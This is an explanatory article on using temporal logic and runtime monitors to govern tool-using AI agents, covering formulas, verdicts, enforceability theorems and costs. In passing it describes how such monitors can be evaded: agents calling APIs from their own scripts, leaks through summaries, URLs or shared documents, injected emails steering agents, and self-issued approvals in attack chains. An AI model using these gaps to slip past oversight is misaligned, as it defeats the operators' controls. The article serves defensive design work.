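# Temporal logic and runtime monitoring for governing autonomous agents: where formal policies fail

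## How a rule becomes a formula and a monitor checks it

Runtime monitoring is checking what a system does against a rule while the system runs. If the rule is a formula in a logic with exact semantics, a program can do the checking, and the rule counts as a *formal policy*. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. NASA researchers were among the first to monitor running programs against such formulas, with spacecraft and rovers in mind. Other groups have since applied the method to business processes and, more recently, to AI agents that act through software tools.

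*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries it out through a sequence of actions that a language model chooses as it goes. The actions may be database queries, web requests, emails, payments or pieces of code. An agent asked for a quarterly report might read customer records, open a financial database, fetch competitors' prices from the web and email the result. It might take a different sequence of actions if given the same task again.

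Some violations are visible only in a sequence of steps. Reading a database and emailing an outside address are both ordinary actions, but reading confidential records and then sending that email may amount to a leak. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, add more cases: a transfer is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, a deletion because no one approved it, and a command to a physical device because it came too soon after the last one. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in an email or a web page, which can steer an agent through a series of calls that each look harmless.

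### Operators, clocks and names

LTL treats time as a sequence of discrete steps. At each step, every *atomic proposition*, a basic statement such as "a transfer was made", is either true or false. The usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") combine propositions within a step, and temporal operators relate what is true at different steps.

| Operator | Reading | True at step *i* when |
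|---|---|---|
| □φ | always φ | φ holds at step *i* and at every later step |
| ◇φ | eventually φ | φ holds at step *i* or at some later step |
| ○φ | next φ | φ holds at step *i* + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds at some step *j* ≥ *i*, and φ holds at every step from *i* up to *j* − 1 |
| ◆φ | once φ | φ holds at step *i* or at some earlier step |

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) write "always stop at red lights" as □(red_light → stop). Their rule that a valid invoice must eventually be paid becomes □(invoice → ◇paid), and a payment months later still satisfies it. The "next" operator, ○, is stricter. In the demonstration system from *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025), a main agent hands over to a greeting agent, which must greet at the next step and hand back at the step after that. In LTL, this rule is □(to_greeter →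 ○(greet ∧ ○to_main)). For "until", Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) give the formula ¬p U init in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, which means that nothing bad (p) happens before the program has called its initialisation function.

Plain LTL has no clock and no variables for data such as the payee or the file, so the proposition "a transfer was made" is the same whoever receives the money. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds both. It attaches a time window to an operator, so that ◆[0,30d] φ means "φ held at some point in the last thirty days", and its variables range over data, with ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "for some". *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) illustrates the combination with a fraud rule that no customer may withdraw more than $10,000 in total within thirty days. In its sample log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and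 another $6,000 on day 30, and the tool reports her with the sum of $12,000. Charlie withdraws $11,000 in total but does not break the rule, because his two withdrawals are forty days apart.

Time windows also allow a rule about the future to be rewritten as a condition on the past. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) does this with the rule *"Whenever the system processes data, it must notify the user within 30 days."* The rewritten condition is that every processing event more than 30 days old has been followed by a notification, which a program can test at any moment from the record so far.

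The rule that will serve as the running example is a simple one for an agent with access to a bank account: no transfer to a payee without prior approval for that payee. As a formula,

□∀p (transfer(p) → ◆approved(p)).

At every step, for every payee p, if the agent transfers money to p, an approval for p has already occurred. Kekatos and colleagues use the same form of rule for destructive actions such as deleting or purging, which require an approval earlier in the record. A firm that wants approvals to lapse after a day could replace ◆ with ◆[0,24h].

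### From a log to a verdict

The program checks a *trace*, the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. It does not include the model's internal reasoning. Whoever builds the system decides how finely to divide the trace into steps, and Kaptein and colleagues note that coarse steps leave a policy fewer places to act. In MonPoly, events that share a time point have no order among themselves. Because ◆ covers the current step, an approval and a transfer logged together would satisfy a rule requiring prior approval, even if the transfer happened first.

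Raw events are text and function calls, whereas the formula is about propositions. A *labelling function* connects them by taking the history so far and returning the set of atomic propositions that hold now. For a tool named send_money, matching the name may be enough. An approval that reads "yes, go ahead" is harder to label because the payee may have been named three messages earlier, so the function has to look back through the conversation. Alamdari and colleagues count classifiers, unit tests, human feedback and language models as possible labelling functions.

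Kekatos and colleagues show the step on a real log from STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which an agent makes a chain of tool calls. In one chain, the agent calls search_db, read, confirm_for_deletion and delete. Their labelling function drops the two read-only calls and labels the others as an approval and a destructive action. The approval comes first, so the monitor reports nothing, which is correct under the formula. But every chain in STAC is an attack, and the "approval" is one of the agent's own tool calls.

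A *monitor* is the program that reads the labelled trace step by step, and its output is a *verdict*. Bauer and colleagues define three. The verdict is "violated" if no possible continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if every continuation would, and "not yet decided" otherwise. They argue that two values would mislead, because a tester needs to know whether a property is settled for good or merely unbroken so far. Here is the payee rule on a trace of four events:

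| Event | What happens | Proposition that holds | Payees approved so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manager approves payment to Acme | approved(Acme) | Acme | not yet decided |
| 2 | The agent transfers money to Acme | transfer(Acme) | Acme | not yet decided |
| 3 | The agent reads an email that asks for payment to Birch | none | Acme | not yet decided |
| 4 | The agent transfers money to Birch | transfer(Birch) | Acme | violated |

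The second verdict is not "satisfied", even though the transfer to Acme complied with the rule. The rule begins with □, so a later transfer could always break it, and no finite number of compliant events can produce that verdict. After event 4, nothing can repair the breach. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale of four values, on which the payee rule is "currently satisfied" after each of the first three events and "permanently violated" after the fourth. The invoice rule, with one bill outstanding, would be "currently violated" because it fails if the trace ends here, but a payment could still fix that.

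MonPoly searches for violations directly. It negates the policy, which here gives transfer(p) ∧ ¬◆approved(p), and at each step lists the values of p that make this formula true. On the trace above, the list is empty until event 4, when it contains Birch, so the report names the payee as well as flagging the breach. MonPoly keeps intermediate results in tables and updates them as events arrive. The payee rule needs only one table, the column of approved payees.

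### Rewriting the formula after each step

*Progression* is another way to compute a verdict, and it shows most plainly what a monitor has to remember. After each step the monitor rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace must satisfy; Winkler and colleagues describe the result as the "remainder" of the property. Write prg(φ, σ) for the remainder of φ when σ is the set of propositions true now. The main rules are short:

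- prg(p, σ) is True if p is in σ, and False if it is absent
- prg(○φ, σ) = φ
- prg(□φ, σ) = prg(φ, σ) ∧ □φ
- prg(◇φ, σ) = prg(φ, σ) ∨ ◇φ
- prg(φ U ψ, σ) = prg(ψ, σ) ∨ (prg(φ, σ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

The monitor keeps the connectives ¬, ∧ and ∨ in place and rewrites their operands. The verdict is "violated" if the remaining formula ever simplifies to False, and "satisfied" if it ever simplifies to True.

Take the invoice rule □(invoice → ◇paid) over two steps. At the first step, an invoice arrives and the agent doesn't pay. The rule for □ keeps a copy of the whole formula and adds what the invoice has triggered, so the remainder is ◇paid ∧ □(invoice → ◇paid). The first conjunct requires an eventual payment, and the second applies the rule to future invoices. At the second step, the agent pays, so ◇paid becomes True and drops out, leaving the original formula. The remainder never simplifies to True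 or False, however many steps follow, so this rule, like some other sensible rules, never gets a final verdict from a finite trace.

The payee rule refers to past events, but this form of progression works forwards, so someone has to restate the rule first. For a single payee, it becomes "no transfer until approval". The formula ¬transfer U approved would also require that approval eventually arrives, whereas the original rule allows a payee who is never approved and never paid. The faithful version is therefore (¬transfer U approved) ∨ □¬transfer. For Acme, event 1 turns this formula into True, and the monitor can stop tracking Acme. For Birch, event 3 leaves the formula unchanged, and event 4 turns both halves into False.

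The usual alternative to progression is to compile the formula before the run into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that changes state with each event. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression for language-model agents because an operator can add or drop a rule without recompiling, and because the remaining formula stays readable. For example, a remainder of ◇paid can go into the agent's prompt as a reminder of what it still has to do.

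### Acting on the verdict

Bauer and colleagues limit runtime verification to detecting violations, either during the run (online) or afterwards from a log (offline), without changing the program's behaviour. *Runtime enforcement* adds a component that blocks, changes or inserts actions so that the policy holds. *Maris* (2025), an enforcement system for groups of cooperating language-model agents, runs MonPoly on the negated policy. If the output is empty, the action complies with every policy. Any other output triggers the response the operator has configured. Alamdari and colleagues propose gentler interventions. Their monitor estimates whether a violation is coming and can then make the model try again, add a reminder to its prompt, or hand the turn to a safer model.

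A monitor can prevent an action only if it checks the action beforehand. In the example, it has to check the proposed transfer to Birch before the bank receives it, because a check of the finished log can only record the loss. Every action also has to pass through the monitor. An agent that can write and run code might call the bank's interface from its own script, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that their framework assumes the architecture prevents this but does not prove it.

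A temporal policy does a different job from the controls organisations already use on agents. An instruction in the prompt ("never pay anyone without approval") makes a bad transfer less likely but cannot stop one that the model attempts. Access control blocks types of action, so an agent without payment rights cannot pay. But an agent allowed to both read the database and send email can leak data, because its permissions don't depend on what it did earlier. A filter on single calls can refuse a transfer above a set amount or catch a social security number in an email, but it has no record of the confidential file the agent opened ten steps before. Kaptein and colleagues make this comparison without an experiment, though the stateless controls hardly need one, since a check that ignores history cannot enforce a rule that depends on it. The distinction is less sharp in practice. Kekatos and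 colleagues grant that some rule engines for agents keep state and that, with enough custom code, a programmer can make them check a finite history. But those engines lack a shared, exact semantics, so each application gets its own code, which is hard to audit or reuse.

### From the goal to the intervention

An organisation's goal goes through several translations before a monitor can enforce it, and each translation can fail in a different way. The payee rule starts from a *governance goal*, for example that the firm pays only people it owes. The written rule, which requires prior approval, only approximates that goal. An approval given last spring for a small bill would satisfy the rule for a large transfer today, and an agent could comply with the rule but defeat its purpose by misleading a clerk into approving the wrong payee.

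The formula can misstate the written rule. If the author leaves out the variable and writes □(transfer → ◆approved), Acme's approval also clears the payment to Birch, and the monitor reports no violation in any of the four events. Other mistakes can be much harder to notice. MFOTL collects values into sets, which merge duplicates, so the withdrawal rule of Basin and colleagues needs an extra term to keep equal amounts from different days separate. Without that term, Alice's two $6,000 withdrawals would count as one, and the monitor would not flag her. A formula may also be *vacuous*, meaning true only because its triggering condition never occurs. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* points out that "Once a notification has been sent, the next must follow within 30 days" holds on any trace with no notifications.

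The monitor checks the formula against labelled events. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are correct for any LTL formula, provided the labelling function is perfect. Real labelling functions make mundane mistakes. Kekatos and colleagues found that their search for the approval word "ack" also matched the names of unrelated tools for Slack, the messaging service. If a labelling function labels "I'll think about it" as an approval, the monitor will apply the formula correctly to a false label.

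Even with a sound formula and accurate labels, the monitor may never reach a verdict, as with the unpaid invoice, or may need so much time or memory that the agent has moved on before it finishes. The last step, the intervention, can also fail. It can come after the money has left, or respond to a false alarm and hold up a payment that was due. It can also block the action and still fail because, as Kaptein and colleagues warn, a constraint may lead the agent to do something else that nobody anticipated.

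## What theory says a monitor can detect or prevent

A monitor can report a breach of the payee rule as soon as it happens, but a monitor for the invoice rule, □(invoice → ◇paid), never reaches a final verdict, however long it runs. This difference comes from the rules themselves, so better programming would not remove it. Theorists have worked out which rules can be decided from a finite trace and which a monitor can enforce by intervening. Some rules can be decided but not enforced. If the invoice rule set a 30-day deadline, for instance, a monitor could detect that a bill was still unpaid after 31 days, but it could not have prevented this by blocking the agent's actions.

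### What a finite trace can settle

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a monitor observes only a finite beginning of one, called a *prefix*. In the three-valued semantics of Bauer and colleagues, a *bad* prefix has the verdict "violated" because no continuation can satisfy the formula, and a *good* prefix has the verdict "satisfied" because no continuation can violate it. Both verdicts are final, so they also hold for every extension of the prefix.

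In a *safety property*, every violating trace has a bad prefix. The payee rule is an example, and its bad prefixes are those that contain an unapproved transfer. In a *co-safety property*, every satisfying trace has a good prefix. "The agent eventually sends the report" is a co-safety property because any prefix in which the agent sends the report is good. It is also a *liveness property*, meaning that any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. A monitor can therefore confirm that the agent sent the report, but it can never rule out that the agent will send it later.

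| Formula | Example | Can a finite trace prove a violation? | Can a finite trace prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| □¬p | The agent never deletes the audit log | yes | no |
| ◇p | The agent eventually sends the report | no | yes |
| ○p | The agent greets the customer at the next step | yes | yes |
| □◇p | The agent never stops making backups | no | no |
| □(p → ◇q) | After every invoice, the agent eventually pays | no | no |

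The last row is the invoice rule, and the proof is short. Take any finite trace, with any mix of invoices and payments, and continue it in two ways:

- The agent pays at the next step, and no invoice ever arrives again. Every earlier invoice now has a payment after it, so the formula holds.
- An invoice arrives at the next step, and the agent never pays again. The formula fails.

Both continuations are possible after every finite trace, so no finite trace is good or bad. The same holds for a version with a variable for individual invoices, because the first continuation then needs one payment for each outstanding invoice, which is still a finite number of steps.

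Bauer and colleagues call a prefix *ugly* if no finite continuation of it is good or bad, so there is no point in monitoring further. Following a definition by Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks, they call a formula *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefix. The invoice rule is not monitorable, because even the empty trace is ugly. Its compiled monitor has a single state that always outputs "not yet decided".

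Such formulas are common. Bauer and colleagues ran their monitor generator on a public collection of temporal specifications, of which 97 were usable LTL formulas. For 43 of them (44 in a later passage of the article), the generator produced one of these single-state monitors. The other formulas were all monitorable. The collection came from the design of concurrent and reactive systems, where engineers analyse a model and can reason about infinite traces. People who write rules for a monitor may produce fewer unmonitorable ones, but the figure suggests that people who write requirements naturally use "eventually".

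Monitorability is also a weak guarantee. The conjunction of the payee rule and the invoice rule counts as monitorable because it has no ugly prefix: from any prefix that is not already bad, one transfer to an unapproved payee would produce a definite violation. Yet an agent that pays only approved payees and then ignores every later invoice breaks the formula without ever causing a verdict. An operator who tests a long policy as a single formula could find it monitorable even though several of its rules are not. Testing each rule separately avoids this problem.

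If a monitor never reports a violation of a safety property, the trace complies with that property, but Bauer and colleagues show that this doesn't hold for all monitorable formulas. Their counterexample is ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ □p, which could describe an agent that must draft (p) or edit (q) until it publishes (r), unless it drafts forever. Endless drafting satisfies the formula and endless editing violates it, but in both cases the monitor outputs "not yet decided" at every step.

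### What a deadline adds

The usual remedy is a time limit. In MFOTL, the invoice rule becomes □(invoice → ◇[0,30d] paid). If an invoice arrives on day 0 and no payment has followed by day 31, the prefix is bad, because any later payment falls outside the window. Every violation produces a bad prefix like this, so the bounded rule is a safety property. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the same conversion for access to a shared resource. The rule that no user waits forever is not a safety property, since any partial run can continue in a way that gives the user access, but it becomes one if the wait has a set maximum.

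The conversion requires a clock. If the trace contains only messages and tool calls, and the agent goes idle after the invoice arrives, nothing in the trace marks day 31. Basin, Jugé and colleagues handle this in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by adding a "tick" event for every unit of time and considering only traces in which the ticks never stop.

The original rule sets no deadline, and none can be derived from it. Whatever limit the bounded rule uses, a payment made one day after it breaks that rule but satisfies the original. With a thirty-day limit, an alarm about a payment on day 45 is a false alarm under the original rule. If the supplier's contract allows only fourteen days, a payment on day 25 passes the monitor even though it is late. Whoever writes the formula also has to decide whether the thirty days run from the date on the invoice or the date it arrives, and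 whether a dispute stops the clock. If the firm's written policy doesn't cover these points, the person writing the formula is making policy.

A firm could instead require payment before the agent's session ends. The session's last event then determines whether the agent complied, but a bill that arrives in the final minute and is still unpaid when the session ends counts as a breach, even if the agent pays it first thing the next morning.

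Another reply keeps the original rule and makes the verdicts more informative. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (2007), split "not yet decided" into "possibly true" and "possibly false". Roughly, these match the "currently satisfied" and "currently violated" of Winkler and colleagues. Here are the three approaches on one trace with two invoices:

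| Day | Event | No deadline, three values | No deadline, four values | 30-day deadline, three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Invoice A arrives | not yet decided | possibly false | not yet decided |
| 12 | The agent pays A | not yet decided | possibly true | not yet decided |
| 20 | Invoice B arrives | not yet decided | possibly false | not yet decided |
| 51 | The clock ticks, with B unpaid | not yet decided | possibly false | violated |
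| 60 | The agent pays B | not yet decided | possibly true | violated |

The four-valued verdict tracks the state of the account, which is useful on a dashboard. But "possibly false" is normal while any bill is open, and the verdict is the same on day 51 as on day 20. An operator who wants to act on it must decide how long it may last. That limit is again a deadline, but it is written in an operations manual instead of in the formula that an auditor could read.

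### What a monitor can enforce by halting

A monitor must do more to enforce a policy than to detect violations of it. Schneider analysed the simplest kind of enforcement monitor, which checks each step of a program just before it runs and terminates the program if the step would break the policy. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

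The proof assumes that the monitor judges the current run alone, without information about what the program will do next or might have done instead, and that it must reject an unacceptable run after finitely many steps. It also cannot allow a breach that the program might later repair, because the program might stop first. Under the invoice rule, a run that stops with an unpaid bill is a breach. The monitor would therefore have to halt the agent as soon as a bill arrives, even in runs where the agent was about to pay, so a monitor of this kind cannot enforce the rule exactly.

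Halting monitors can be combined, so running one that enforces the payee rule alongside one that protects the audit log enforces both rules. But stopping a run early never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that stops the agent before its first step also enforces the payee rule. Basin and colleagues therefore require a monitor to be both *sound*, meaning it prevents every run that breaks the policy, and *transparent*, meaning it never terminates a run that complies. A claim that a monitor "prevented all violations" covers only soundness, and the monitor may also have stopped compliant runs.

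Schneider also noted that some safety properties have no enforcing monitor. Basin and colleagues explain why by dividing actions into those that are *controllable*, which the monitor can prevent, and those that are *only observable*. A clock tick is only observable, since nothing can stop time. They compare two policies, both of them safety properties:

- After a failure, no login may occur for at least three time units. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can refuse logins until enough ticks have gone by. This policy is enforceable.
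- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. Suppose a request comes in and three ticks follow without a delivery. The trace still complies, so the monitor must let it stand. The next event is a fourth tick, which the monitor cannot refuse, and that tick breaks the policy. No monitor can enforce it.

Their general condition is that every violation must result from a controllable action. The 30-day invoice rule fails this condition for the same reason as the delivery policy. The violation occurs when day 30 ends, which the monitor can't control. A monitor can block any payment, email or deletion that the agent proposes, but blocking actions can't prevent an omission such as failing to pay, and halting the agent only guarantees that the invoice goes unpaid.

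For an agent that works through software tools, the controllable actions are typically its own proposed tool calls. The monitor can only observe incoming emails, tool results, a manager's decisions and the clock. It can enforce the payee rule because the breach is a transfer that the agent proposes and the monitor can refuse. It could not enforce a rule that no one may withdraw an approval after the payment has gone out, because the breach would be the manager's act. If a finite automaton can express a policy, a designer can use an algorithm to check before deployment whether the policy is enforceable. Basin and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known methods take exponential time in the worst case. They also prove that no algorithm can decide enforceability for the broader class of policies that need a context-free grammar.

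### Inserting, delaying and predicting

A monitor can also change a program's sequence of actions without stopping the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes automata that *suppress* the program's actions or *insert* actions of their own. An automaton that can do both is an *edit automaton*, and it can enforce some properties that Schneider's monitors cannot.

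The natural way to fix an omission is insertion, where the monitor performs the missing action itself. On day 30, it could pay the bill. *Runtime Enforcement for Control System Security* takes this approach with industrial controllers that an attacker may have compromised. Its monitors suppress or correct wrong actions, and emit the right action when the controller fails to. The specification is a regular expression over a known set of controller actions, so the monitor can get a correct next action from it. Inserting a payment is harder because the formula contains the proposition "paid" but not the amount, the account number or any sign that the invoice is genuine. The firm gave the agent the job of supplying those. A monitor with authority to pay every overdue bill would also pay a forged one, and anyone able to email the firm could trigger such a payment.

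Suppression can also help if the monitor only delays an action. Suppose the rule is that the agent must eventually pay for everything it orders. The monitor can hold each order until the agent issues the payment, then release both together. If the payment never comes, the order never goes out, and the rule holds. The inventors of edit automata later proved that this technique enforces a class they named *infinite renewal properties*, in which an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties.

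The theorem assumes that the monitor can hold actions back indefinitely. That assumption is doubtful for agents, because an agent usually chooses its next step after reading the result of the last one, and an order that the monitor is holding returns no confirmation. Holding actions back can also block a compliant agent forever. If the agent always places a new order before paying for the previous one, every order may eventually be paid for, but after the first order at least one is always unpaid. A monitor that waits until nothing is owed would therefore never release any of the orders. Incoming invoices are a bigger problem, because the monitor cannot hold back a bill that a supplier has already sent.

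A monitor that predicts breaches can avoid some of these problems by acting before they happen. Schneider's theorem doesn't cover monitors with information about future steps. He wrote that such information makes a monitor more powerful, but that how much more was an open question. Alamdari and colleagues define a predictive monitor as a program that computes the probability that a chosen pattern of verdicts, such as any sequence containing "violated", will appear at the current step or within the next *k* steps. One way to estimate this probability is to have the model generate several possible continuations and count how many match the pattern.

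For the original invoice rule, the predicted probability of a violation would be zero at every horizon, because the verdict "violated" never appears. Prediction therefore requires a rule that a finite trace can break, such as one with a deadline. If the invoice rule had a deadline, a warning on day 25 would leave time for a reminder, though a plain timer could provide the same warning with almost no computation. Sampling is more useful for predicting breaches that the agent itself is about to commit.

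Sampling requires extra calls to the model at each checked step. In the simplest version that Alamdari and colleagues describe, the sampled futures contain no new inputs beyond the next step, so the estimate doesn't account for a malicious email that arrives two steps later. The output is a probability, so the operator must set a threshold and accept some false alarms. Alamdari and colleagues prove soundness for verdicts on what has already happened, but not for forecasts.

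### Whether an email depended on a file

Every rule so far is one that a single trace either satisfies or breaks. Some governance goals are of another kind. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file about a merger and then emails a client to confirm a meeting on Tuesday. The firm wants to know whether the email gave anything away. The answer depends on what the agent would have written if the file had said something else. Compare two agents:

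| What the file says | Agent A proposes | Agent B proposes |
|---|---|---|
| The merger is going ahead | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| The merger is off | Tuesday | Wednesday |

Agent A's email reveals nothing about the file, but any client who knows the code can learn from Agent B's email whether the merger is going ahead. If it is, the two agents produce identical traces, so no program that reads only the trace can allow one email and block the other.

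Schneider pointed out that whether information flows from one variable to another in a given run depends partly on the values that the second takes in other possible runs. He and Michael Clarkson later introduced the term *hyperproperty* for such requirements. While an ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, where each inner set contains all the traces that an acceptable system could produce. "The email does not depend on the file" is a hyperproperty because showing a violation requires at least two traces.

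Claims about what a system *could* do raise a similar difficulty. *A Foundation for Runtime Monitoring* (Francalanza, Aceto and colleagues, 2017) uses a logic that can express the property that a server can accept another request after every one it has served. The paper notes that a single finite trace may hold too little information for a verdict on properties about several executions. An AI policy might well contain a claim of this type, such as "The operator can stop the agent at any time." A log in which nobody pressed the stop button is no evidence for or against that claim.

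Extra blocking can also violate an information-flow policy, although it cannot violate a safety property. Schneider observed that a set of runs can be free of information flow while a subset of it is not. For example, a monitor might let an agent send its usual Tuesday email to a client unless the file mentions a merger. The agent's own behaviour leaked nothing, but the monitor's blocking lets a client who gets no email infer that there is a merger.

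In practice, monitors enforce a substitute policy that can be checked on a single trace. Schneider's example is a policy of no sending after a file read, which a two-state automaton can enforce. The automaton starts in a state that allows sending, moves to the other state at the first read, and rejects any later send. In LTL, the version for confidential files is □(send → ¬◆read_confidential). Schneider describes this kind of rule as a stronger policy that implies the absence of information flow but is not equivalent to it.

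The rule blocks too much because it stops Agent A as well as Agent B. Once an agent has opened one confidential file, it can send nothing for the rest of the trace, so an assistant that handles personnel matters in the morning could not confirm a lunch in the afternoon. An operator can lift the restriction after an hour or at the start of a new task, but a language model may carry what it read into the next task through its notes or conversation history.

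The stronger policy also misses some leaks. It rules them out only if "read" and "send" cover every way for data to enter and leave. An agent may get the contents of a confidential file from another agent's summary, which does not count as a read. It may also request a web address that contains the data, which the labelling function records as a search. The policy can also miss a leak because of the order of events. If the agent shares an empty document with a client, then reads the file and pastes its contents into the document, no event after the read counts as a forbidden send.

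A firm could test more directly whether the file affected the email by running the agent again on a dummy file and comparing the two emails. The second run costs as much as the first and must happen in a sandbox, so that the agent does not send or pay anything twice. One dummy file also tests only one alternative. Most language-model agents choose their words with some randomness, so the two emails may differ for reasons unrelated to the file. The firm would then have to compare two distributions of emails, which takes many runs. That may be feasible before deployment, but it is poorly suited to a check that must finish before a particular email goes out.

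### What the theorems take for granted

These results apply to a monitor that reads an accurate record. Taleb (2024), in *A Multi-Trace Model for Runtime Enforcement and Verification Under Uncertainty*, notes that most approaches to runtime verification assume complete and error-free access to the trace. She instead replaces each uncertain event with the set of events it might have been and runs the monitor on all the possibilities. Suppose a manager writes "yes, go ahead" when two payments are under discussion, and the agent then pays Birch. The payee rule is unbroken if the manager meant Birch and permanently broken if the manager meant Acme. The monitor therefore returns both verdicts, so the operator learns that the record is ambiguous but not whether the payment should have gone out.

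A monitor without this refinement relies on one reading, and its definite verdicts are final. In the version of the payee rule that tracks each payee separately, one mistaken approval label for Birch turns Birch's formula into True. The monitor then stops tracking Birch, and every later transfer to Birch passes. A mistaken transfer label can leave a permanent "violated" verdict against an agent that did nothing wrong. Alamdari and colleagues deal with this second error by resetting the monitor after each violation so that it can report later ones. They describe the aim as "reasonable compliance", which allows for noise in the labels. Someone must then decide how many breaches are reasonable, and for payments to a fraudster that number may be zero.

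The theorems also don't address whether a formula expresses what its author meant. The faulty payee rule without its variable, under which Acme's approval also clears Birch, passes every test in the theory. It is a safety property with no ugly prefix, and it can be violated only by a transfer, which the monitor can block.

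## What it costs to check a rule while the agent runs

The theorems about detection and enforcement don't limit how long a check may take. But a running agent has to wait for the verdict before each payment or email, and the operator pays for the memory and computing the check uses. The size of the monitor, the data it keeps, the labels, and coordination between agents can all add overhead. Most published figures cover only one or two of these four sources, so one paper can report microseconds and another minutes.

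### The size of the monitor

A compiled monitor needs little computation during the run, because each event takes one lookup in a table of states, but the table can be very large. Bauer and colleagues build theirs by translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula, and then making that automaton deterministic, which can cause a second exponential increase.

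The number of states a monitor needs can grow exponentially even when a rule only counts steps. Suppose an agent must run a recheck exactly ten steps after every quarantine. In LTL the rule is □(quarantine → ○¹⁰recheck), where ○¹⁰ stands for ten "next" operators in a row. The monitor's state has to record which of the last ten steps contained a quarantine, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, and a gap of twenty steps raises that to more than a million.

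Data can cause the second exponential. Suppose an agent may make only one transfer, which must go to a payee approved earlier, and each payee has a five-bit number. An LTL formula can compare the numbers bit by bit, so it stays short. But five bits allow 32 payees, which gives 2³² possible sets of approved payees, about 4.3 billion. The automaton needs a separate state for each set, because any two sets differ on some payee, and a transfer to that payee would be allowed under one set but not the other.

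Both explosions come from listing every state in advance. A program that stores ten pending steps as ten bits, or the approved payees as a set, needs very little memory. Progression also avoids the table because it writes down only the remainders that occur, but those can grow too. If a second invoice arrives before the first payment, the invoice rule leaves ◇paid ∧ ◇paid ∧ □(invoice → ◇paid), and the monitor has to remove the duplicate. Remainders such as ○³recheck ∧ ○⁷recheck have no duplicates, so the formula gets longer with each open obligation. In the worst case, a remainder built from *n* parts of the original formula can need on the order of 2ⁿ terms.

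Progression can also miss a contradiction. For example, one rule may require the agent to eventually delete a draft while another forbids it from ever deleting anything, which together give ◇delete ∧ □¬delete. No continuation satisfies both, so the correct verdict is "violated" from the start. But progression returns the same formula after every step without a deletion, and ordinary simplification doesn't reduce it to False. Finding the conflict requires checking whether the remaining formula is satisfiable, which is PSPACE-complete for LTL.

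In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) run a solver on every tool call. Their system, Agent-C, translates the rules and the trace, including the proposed call, into first-order logic. The solver, Z3, then looks for a way to finish the trace without a violation. Z3 reuses work from earlier checks, but the problem still grows with the trace, and no algorithm can decide whether every first-order formula is satisfiable. The researchers cap each solver run at two minutes.

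Rules about the past that involve no data take far less memory and computation to check. ◆φ is true now if φ is true now or if ◆φ was true one step ago, so the monitor can store a single bit instead of the whole history. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu published a general method based on this idea in 2002. It keeps a fixed number of bits for each formula, and the work per step grows only with the formula's length. The rule against sending anything after a confidential read needs one bit, however many events have occurred. Kaptein and colleagues likewise propose keeping a small record for each agent task, containing, for example, the highest data sensitivity so far, whether an approval has occurred, and the number of steps. Each update takes constant time, and the record is enough to check every example policy in their paper.

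### Data and time windows

Variables change the picture, because the monitor now needs state for each payee, file or customer. Take a company with 1,000 agents, each making two tool calls a minute, and a rule that no agent may open a person's record without that person's consent in the last 24 hours:

□∀s (access(s) → ◆[0,24h] consent(s)).

To check whether a person has consented in the past 24 hours, the monitor needs only the time of their latest consent, because if any of their consents is less than 24 hours old, the latest one is too. The monitor can overwrite that time when a new consent arrives and delete it after a day, and it doesn't need to store any other events. If 40,000 people consent in a day, the table has 40,000 entries. Storing all 2.88 million calls that the fleet makes in 24 hours, and searching them at each access, would be slower and take more memory.

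The shortcut depends on the exact wording of the rule:

| Condition on the action | What the monitor can keep |
|---|---|
| The person consented within the last 24 hours | the latest consent time for each person |
| The same, with no withdrawal since | the latest consent time, deleted on withdrawal |
| The person first consented at least 24 hours ago | the earliest consent time for each person |
| Agents open a person's record at most 100 times in 24 hours | the times of the last 100 accesses for each person |
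| Payments to a supplier total at most $10,000 in 24 hours | the time and amount of every payment in the window |
| No agent uses the same authorisation code twice | every code ever used |

More specific consent also means more permissions to track. If one consent form covers 25 recipients and four purposes, and people can withdraw each permission separately, the form creates 100 entries. Forty thousand such forms create four million entries, more than the number of events in the log.

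No monitor can fully enforce the last rule in the table with a fixed amount of memory. If two histories contain different sets of used codes, some code is in only one of them, and its next use breaks the rule after that history but not after the other. The monitor therefore needs a different memory state for every possible set, so its memory grows for as long as new codes arrive. At 16 bytes a code and one code per call, the fleet would add about 46 MB a day, or 17 GB a year. Keeping codes for only 24 hours would hold the total at about 46 MB, but someone could then reuse a stolen code on the second day. The payee rule has a milder form of the same problem, because its table grows with every new approved payee unless approvals expire.

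Time windows that extend into the future also take memory. If every access must lead to a notification within a day, the monitor has to store the accesses that haven't yet led to one. For this reason, MonPoly accepts future operators only if their windows have an end.

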